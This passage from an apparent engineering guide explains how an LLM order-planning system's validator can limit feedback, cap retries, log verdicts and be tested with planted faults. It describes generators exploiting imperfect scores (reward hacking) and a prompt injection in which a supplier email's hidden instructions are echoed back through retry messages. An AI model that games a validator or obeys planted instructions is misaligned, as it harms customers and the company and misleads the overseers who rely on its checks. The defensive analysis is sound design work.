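Keeping earlier attempts in the prompt may also make a faulty check more harmful. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) warns that if a system keeps high-scoring attempts as examples, those that exploit a weakness in the score will lead later attempts to exploit it too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting replies too aggressively by an imperfect score must lower their true quality. Neither concern applies strongly to the order system, which stops at the first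 accepted plan. Both would matter more if it generated a hundred plans and chose the one a scoring model rated highest.

### What repeated tests give away

Statisticians have a theory of this problem for *holdout sets*, the data that researchers set aside to test a model. Each test result reveals a little about the data, and researchers who keep adjusting their model in response can end up fitting it to the holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how to bound this risk by counting bits. If all the earlier results fit into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of results, so the upper limit on the chance of a misleading test grows by at most a factor of 2^k.

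For example, suppose the generator writes a reusable workflow, and the validator tests it on a hidden set of past orders. Assume the chance that these orders give a misleading result is at most 1 in 10,000 for a workflow written without feedback. If the validator returns only pass or fail, a four-attempt loop has five possible feedback histories, and the generator might write a different workflow after each. The limit for its next workflow is therefore 5 in 10,000. If the validator also assigns each failure to one of seven categories, there are 2,801 possible histories and the limit rises to 28%. These are worst cases, and the true chance may be much lower.

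Dwork and colleagues also designed a test that compares a model's score on its training data with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, the researcher receives only a one-bit confirmation. Otherwise, the researcher receives a figure with random noise added.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) applied a similar idea to machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many versions and see a public score. Their method publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. As the number of submissions rises, its worst-case error grows much more slowly than the usual public scoreboard's. But on real entries from one competition, the two scoreboards barely differed, because the entrants had overfitted little.

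Both methods are less effective if people pool results from several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test cases the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A validator that limits feedback per chat has the same weakness.

This theory applies to the hidden orders because they are a sample meant to represent future orders. It applies much less to a stock check on order 5521. A plan that satisfies the rule "at least 20 free units" is what the company wants, so the theory is no reason to hide the rule from the generator.

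When a check is only a sample or a rough guide, retesting on fresh cases is a better safeguard than a vague message. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that when models are trained with automatic checks, the record of a checker's verdicts, however long, can't show which accepted answers are wrong, but independent audits of those answers can. The same reasoning applies to retries, since the record lists both the refund plan and a correct plan as "accepted". A person could compare a sample of accepted plans with what the customers asked for, and keep the findings out of the generator's prompt.

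*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) combines detailed feedback with new cases. Its software writes practice tasks for agents that operate a computer, along with a scoring program for each task. The scoring program must give no credit to the starting state, full credit to a correct result and less than full credit to several near misses. If it fails these checks, the software sends the details only to the model that writes the scoring program. Another model then regenerates the test results, including the near misses, and the software checks everything again. This makes it harder for the scoring program to pass by fitting the old cases, though the paper's experiments test the trained agents, not this part of the design.

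There is little evidence for such safeguards in ordinary use. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) notes that researchers have not consistently evaluated hidden test cases and access control in realistic agent workflows.

### Rejected text that carries instructions

Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden instructions, and the generator copies part of it into a plan as the name of a site. The validator rejects the name and includes it in the retry message, along with the full rejected plan. The attacker's words now appear in a message from the company's own software, and the generator may be more likely to follow them there than in the email.

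Text from other programs can cause the same problem. MITRE distinguishes error messages that a program generates itself from those generated by its environment, such as a language interpreter. The programmer doesn't directly control the wording of the second kind. A parser's error message may include the text it couldn't parse, so passing the message to the generator unchanged can also pass on any instructions in that text.

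However, the generator wrote the rejected plan, so it has usually seen the text already, and it needs to know which part to correct. But a retry may start a new conversation, where the generator sees the text without the email that would show its source.

The validator can usually identify the fault without repeating risky text. It can give the path `/steps/1/args/site` and quote the value only if it contains nothing but capital letters and digits, as a site name like LEEDS2 does. A sentence of instructions would fail this test. The validator can also replace free text in the rejected plan with a note of its length. If the plan doesn't parse at all, it is safer to discard it and request a new one from the original order, although this loses any correct parts.

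### What behaviour and timing still reveal

Withholding the rejection code from the generator still reveals that the plan was rejected. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on a defence against planted instructions, points out that if an error occurs only when a secret meets some condition, each run leaks one bit, however the error is worded. The paper recommends returning successes and errors in the same structure and making both paths through the program take the same time.

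The validator's next action can also reveal the category. If it sends an unknown order number back to the generator for correction but refers a forbidden refund to staff, the customer can tell the two apart even when they see the same message, "We can't complete this request", in both cases. To hide whether order 5522 exists, the system has to take the same action in both cases, for example by ending the loop and asking the customer to check the number.

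Response times can differ too. If the validator first looks up the order and then checks its owner, an existing order takes two lookups and a missing one takes one. A single query for "order 5522 belonging to this customer" largely avoids this, because it returns nothing whether the order is missing or belongs to someone else. The system can also hold all refusals until a fixed time has passed. The seconds a language model needs to reply would probably hide a difference of a few milliseconds in one chat, but averaging many chats could reveal it. A wait for a manager's approval is too long to hide this way.

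### A disclosure plan for the order system

The table compares the main designs:

| Design | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One generic reply for every rejection | most of the detail about data and policy | the generator has to guess what to correct |
| Full detail for syntax, a generic reply for authorization | the policy's limits | honest users don't learn how to get permission |
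| The same reply for "not found" and "not permitted" | the existence of other people's records | a typing mistake looks like a missing permission |
| Full codes only in logs and for staff | details that the generator doesn't need | staff time, and a log that needs protection |
| Retesting on fresh cases | against plans that merely fit the check | a continuing supply of new cases |

Full detail for syntax is an easy choice, because it depends on the plan and a schema that the generator already has. For authorization, the reply can leave out the reason and still say that another attempt is pointless:

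```json
{
  "verdict": "rejected",
  "retry": false,
  "message": "This request can't be completed here.",
  "reference": "R-2291"
}
```

The field `"retry": false` reveals a little more than KAIJU's generic failure because it rules out a temporary fault, but it also prevents most blind retries. Staff can use the reference to find the full reason in the log.

If customers can read what the generator writes, the order system could divide the information like this:

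| Category | Generator | Customer | Log only |
|---|---|---|---|
| `malformed_plan` | path, expected type, and the value if it is safe to quote | nothing | original text |
| `unknown_name` | step and name, plus the registered names for actions and sites; for an order number, the neutral reply | for an order number, a request to check it | whether the order exists and who owns it |
| `wrong_order` | the steps involved and the missing condition | nothing | full simulation |
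| `precondition_failed` | step and condition, without stock figures | nothing while retries remain | observed values and revision |
| `snapshot_unusable` | nothing, because the software rechecks the plan | nothing | old and new revisions |
| `customer_decision` | the customer's answer | the choice to make, such as 45 units now or a wait for 50 | stock at each site |
| `not_permitted` | the neutral reply | the neutral reply, with a way to contact staff | rule, limit and identity of the requester |

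For order numbers, the `unknown_name` and `not_permitted` rows need the same neutral reply, including the way to contact staff. Otherwise, the difference would again show which orders exist. If only employees use the system, the `precondition_failed` message can include the stock figures again, since withholding them would make retries harder without protecting anything.

The `customer_decision` row is meant to disclose stock. A customer who ordered 50 units needs to know that only 45 are available, but someone who orders 10,000 could learn the company's total stock from the same question. The company could offer a part-shipment only for paid orders of an ordinary size and refer the rest to staff.

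The validator's log needs protection as well. MITRE advises programmers to consider what would happen if an attacker could read their logs, and never to save passwords in them. In an agent system, the generator may have a tool that opens files. If that tool can reach the validator's log, the generator can read everything the messages left out.

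## Limiting retries and testing the validator

Order 5521 needed only one retry, but some orders will never get an acceptable plan, so the loop needs a limit. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) reports a qualitative survey of 70 open-source agent projects. Those in which a model picks one step after another commonly had no formal limit on recovery attempts. The limit matters for safety as well as cost, because every extra attempt adds to the chance that the validator will accept a faulty plan.

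### A limit for each category

The order system could allow four plans per order in total, including the first, and set a lower limit for some categories:

| Category | New plans allowed | After the last failure |
|---|---|---|
| `malformed_plan` | 2 | a person |
| `unknown_name` | 2 | a person |
| `wrong_order` | 2 | a fallback plan |
| `precondition_failed` | 3 | a fallback plan, then a person |
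| `snapshot_unusable` | none, but up to 3 rechecks of the same plan | a temporary hold on the stock |
| `customer_decision` | none until the customer answers | no action |
| `not_permitted` | none | no action, with the neutral reply |

These numbers are starting points, and a team should adjust them based on its own logs. A much higher total would probably help little, since VeriHarness won at most two more games out of 15 when its calls were doubled from four to eight.

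The counter should belong to the order, so that a customer can't get four more attempts by opening a new chat. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a defence against attacks that use up an agent's resources, similarly keeps one counter for the whole run. Renaming a step or changing the agent's identity doesn't reset it.

Planning and execution need separate limits. *Prefix Executability* (2026) allows five candidate plans before execution and then ten rounds of actions, so a plan that takes several attempts doesn't use up the rounds reserved for execution. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) also tracks time and money separately, and counts failed attempts against the budget because they have already used resources.

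### When to stop early

The loop should stop before its limit if the generator makes the same fault twice, meaning the same category in the same field at the same revision. If the validator first reports "thirty" and then LEEDS2, the generator has made progress, even if the second fault was there from the start. The robot planner in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) ends a trial when the model returns identical output after one retry. The order system should compare each plan with all the earlier ones, since a generator can alternate between two faulty plans.

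Another reason to stop retrying is that the generator has no new information, so another call would only resample. *RegenHarness* (2026), control software for robots, can forbid repeating a failed action unless there is new evidence. For an order, the new evidence could be a delivery, a customer's answer or a fact that earlier messages left out.

Rechecking the same plan because the snapshot was stale doesn't count towards the generator's retry limit. These rechecks need a separate limit, because stock of a popular item may change every few seconds. After three rechecks, the system can temporarily hold the units and check the plan once more.

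### After the last failure

For an ordinary stock order, the fallback can be a short script that takes units from the site with the most stock, then from the site with the next most. Its plan must go through the same validator. If that plan is rejected too, a member of staff needs the order, the rejected plans, the reasons for rejection and a deadline. Wei's design cancels a step that waits too long for a person, so a forgotten request can't stay open forever.

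If nobody can approve a plan, the system should do nothing. In *Prefix Executability*, when all five candidates fail, the executor proceeds without an accepted plan to constrain it. That is reasonable in a benchmark, which scores the outcome, but an order desk that did the same would be running the steps the validator was meant to check.

Doing nothing is safe only if no step has run. *RetryBench* (2026) says that repeating an operation is justified if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later, or if the provider guarantees that repeating the request with the same key won't perform the operation twice. A query that finds no refund yet isn't enough to justify a retry, because the first request may still issue one later.

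### How retries multiply a validator's mistakes

Let the generator write a sound plan with probability p, and let the validator accept a faulty plan with probability b. Assume for now that attempts are independent and that the validator never rejects a sound plan. Each attempt then has three possible results:

```text
sound plan accepted     p
faulty plan accepted    (1 - p) b
faulty plan rejected    r = (1 - p)(1 - b)
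```

A second attempt happens only after one rejection, which has probability r, a third only after two, which has probability r², and so on. The probability that a faulty plan runs within k attempts is therefore

```text
(1 - p) b (1 + r + r² + ... + r^(k-1))  =  (1 - p) b (1 - r^k) / (1 - r)
```

With b = 0.05, the validator misses one faulty plan in 20. The results depend heavily on the generator:

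| | p = 0.1, one attempt | p = 0.1, up to five | p = 0.6, one attempt | p = 0.6, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty plan runs | 4.5% | 16.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Sound plan runs | 10.0% | 37.5% | 60.0% | 96.0% |
| Nothing runs | 85.5% | 45.7% | 38.0% | 0.8% |

The same validator misses more faulty plans from the weak generator because that generator produces many more of them. About 31% of the weak generator's accepted plans are faulty, compared with 3.2% for the better generator. Retries don't change these shares, but they increase the number of orders that get a plan. For the weak generator, retries are worthwhile only if a faulty plan does less than about 2.2 times as much harm as a sound one does good.

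False rejections increase the risk of running a faulty plan, because they give the generator another chance to write one. If the validator rejects a share f of sound plans, the chance of accepting a sound plan falls to p(1 − f), and the chance of rejection, r, rises by pf. With f = 0.2 and up to five attempts, a faulty plan runs in 17.5% of cases for the weak generator and 3.9% for the better one. A sound plan runs in only 31.2% of cases for the weak generator.

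*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for unlimited retries. If each attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability A and an accepted wrong one with probability B, the final answer is wrong with probability B/(A + B), and reaching it takes 1/(A + B) attempts on average. The paper also shows that several independent checks of the same answer can reduce the share of errors. Running the order validator twice would not reduce it, because its fixed rules always give the same result for the same plan and snapshot.

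### When attempts depend on one another

Suppose the generator always gets the same 60% of orders right and always gets the other 40% wrong, with a different faulty plan each time. Its average is still p = 0.6, and a faulty plan still runs in 2.0% of cases after one attempt. But every retry goes to an order that the generator can't solve, so a faulty plan runs in 9.0% of cases after five attempts instead of 3.2%.

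Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect with programming problems. They used HumanEval's standard tests as the validator and a much larger test set to find the faulty programs it accepted. For Llama 3.1 8B, they modelled 58% of the problems as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and the rest as hard, with 13% correct. The standard tests accepted a quarter of the faulty programs.

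With these figures, one rejection raises the probability that a problem is hard from 42% to 83%. By the third attempt, the model is more likely to have a faulty program accepted (21%) than a correct one (15%). Stroebl and colleagues compared four models and found that when the penalty for a faulty program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model, even if computing was free. False acceptances rose much more slowly for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

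Newer models may be just as uneven. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on long chains of arithmetic. Its error rate varied too sharply along a chain for a single average to describe the data.

Dependence between attempts can also reduce the danger. If the generator returns the same faulty plan every time, a validator with fixed rules rejects it every time, and the probability that a faulty plan runs stays at 2.0%. A team can't tell from the average alone which case applies, so it should measure false acceptances separately for each attempt.

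### What Graph Harness proves

Wei's paper proposes Graph Harness, a design for running a plan as a fixed graph of steps. Each step has a timeout and a limited number of retries, and its output must pass a check before the steps that depend on it can start. The paper presents only the design, with no implementation or experiments.

Wei gives a proof sketch that every step of a plan ends in success, failure, cancellation or a skip, within a total time of at most

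```text
sum over steps of  timeout × (retries + 1)
  + sum over steps that need approval of  the time allowed for it
```

If each of the three steps of order 5521 had a ten-second timeout and two retries, and a manager had one hour to approve the shipment, the plan would end within an hour and 90 seconds. The proof assumes that the graph is finite and has no cycles, and that the software can enforce the timeouts. The formula counts only one approval wait per step, but a step might need fresh approval on each retry.

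More importantly, the theorem covers only one version of the plan. When a step can't succeed, Graph Harness may request a new plan with new timeouts and retries, and the theorem doesn't limit how many times this can happen. The order system's total of four does limit it.

Wei also requires the system to retry a step and then adjust its settings before requesting a new plan. This prevents needless replanning after a network fault, but for the shortage at LEEDS it would repeat a reservation that can't succeed, which routing by category avoids.

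Wei expects syntactic checks, in which ordinary code checks fields, types and formats, to have a reliability very close to 1. Semantic checks, which judge whether an output is correct, are harder and may be far less reliable, especially when a language model makes the judgment. The paper doesn't measure the reliability of either kind. The stock test should be closer to syntactic checks in reliability because it is a fixed rule, although an incorrect stock record would still give a wrong verdict.

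A second theorem multiplies the reliabilities of the checks. If each of three steps passes a check with reliability 0.95, all three outputs are correct with probability at least 0.95³, or about 86%. Wei assumes that the errors are independent, but the probability is still at least 85% without that assumption.

The definition of reliability matters much more. The theorem holds only if 0.95 is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and this share may be much lower for a validator that catches 95% of faulty outputs. With the weak generator above, only 69% of accepted plans are correct, so the chance that three steps are all correct is 33%.

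### Testing with planted faults

To test the order validator, a team can start with the accepted plan for order 5521 at revision 418, which reserves 30 units at LEEDS and 20 at YORK, and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Delete the last bracket | `malformed_plan` |
| Write YORK2 for YORK | `unknown_name` at `s2` |
| Put the shipment first | `wrong_order` |
| Move `s2` to LEEDS | `precondition_failed` at `s2` |
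| Sell 15 units at LEEDS after the snapshot | `snapshot_unusable`, then `precondition_failed` at `s1` on the recheck |
| Cut the stock at YORK to 5 | `customer_decision` |
| Replace the plan with a refund from a chat window | `not_permitted` |
| Swap the two reservations | accepted |
| Reserve 40 at LEEDS and 10 at YORK | accepted, with no units left at LEEDS |
| Make ten reservations of five units each | accepted |

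The validator must return the right category and step, since a rejection for the wrong reason leads to the wrong remedy. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) ran a test of this kind with one valid case and seven altered copies, each of which a particular check had to catch. The checks caught all seven, which shows that they are connected, but seven cases can't establish a low error rate. Even if the seven were a random sample of faults, the true miss rate could still be as high as 35% (at 95% confidence). With 300 cases and no misses, the limit would be about 1%.

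A planted fault must also make the plan invalid. Swapping the two reservations leaves the plan sound, so a validator that accepts the swap has not missed a fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) handles the same problem in software by keeping an altered program only if some test can detect the change.

Three further tests cover faults that the single changes can't reveal:

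1. **Combined faults.** Seven categories make 21 pairs. The team should test every pair that can occur together, such as the chat-window refund without an order number, and check that the right fault takes precedence.
2. **A registry that changes during a run.** Staff close YORK after the first rejection, and the generator then chooses YORK. The validator should reject the plan under the new registry, and the retry message should list the current sites. A second version of the test closes YORK halfway through a check, which must use one registry version from beginning to end.
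3. **Replay.** After each change to the validator, the team runs old plans again with the registry and snapshot from that time, and investigates every verdict that differs. Replay catches accidental changes, but an old mistake will still look correct if the new code repeats it.

### What to log, and how the numbers mislead

For each attempt, the log should record the order, the attempt number, the original plan and any repairs, the verdict and the check that produced it, and the category and step. It should also record the schema and registry versions, the facts in the snapshot with their revision, and the tokens and time used. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a navigation benchmark, records the source of every verdict so that researchers can calculate error rates for each kind of check.

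| Number to report | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of first plans accepted | includes faulty plans that the validator missed, and rises if it repairs more faults silently |
| Faults by category | one fault can hide another, and a single order can add several |
| Orders recovered by a retry | rises when first plans get worse, because more orders need a retry |
| False acceptances | depends on whether the team divides by accepted plans, faulty plans or orders |
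| False rejections | an average can hide one rule that rejects everything |
| Cost per accepted plan | falls if the validator becomes too lenient |

A false acceptance rate can vary widely with the choice of denominator. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), a first set of checks accepted 69 answers from a model called Ornith, and final tests rejected 25 of them. The first checks also rejected 39 answers, all of them faulty. The 25 false acceptances are therefore 36% of accepted answers, 39% of faulty answers and 23% of all answers. The formula for retries requires the 39% figure, while someone about to run an accepted plan needs the 36% figure.

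People can find false acceptances in daily use by reviewing accepted plans, but finding false rejections requires reviewing a sample of rejected plans, which teams may forget to do because those plans never ran. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of checkers written by language models, checkers that rejected every case of a task produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections. Similarly, an order desk might have an average false rejection rate of 2% because one faulty rule rejects every shipment from YORK, so it should report the rate for each rule.

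A team should report how often a validator accepts failed results and how often it rejects valid ones, since a stricter validator often reduces one error rate but increases the other. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compared generated checking programs with a language model that judged each result directly. The programs accepted 3.5% of failed results and 77.8% of valid ones, while the model accepted 31.7% and 98.6%. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a final check on retail tasks rejected 83 of 137 failed runs, but also 16 of 92 successful ones. The system with this check wrongly passed 21% of runs as complete, compared with 58% for a minimal system without it. Agents succeeded about equally often in both systems (40% and 38%).

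The cost per accepted plan should include calls spent on orders that never got an accepted plan. *The Retry Tax* (2026) defines the cost per completed task as the average spending on all tasks, including failures, divided by the share completed. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the generator would make an average of 1.67 calls per accepted plan at any limit, ignoring the validator's errors. If it always solved 60% of orders and never solved the rest, raising the limit from one attempt to five would increase the average from 1.67 to 4.33 calls without completing any more orders.

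Counting calls may understate the waste from failed attempts, which tend to use more tokens than successful ones. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that incorrect answers were longer than correct ones in every set of tasks it tested.
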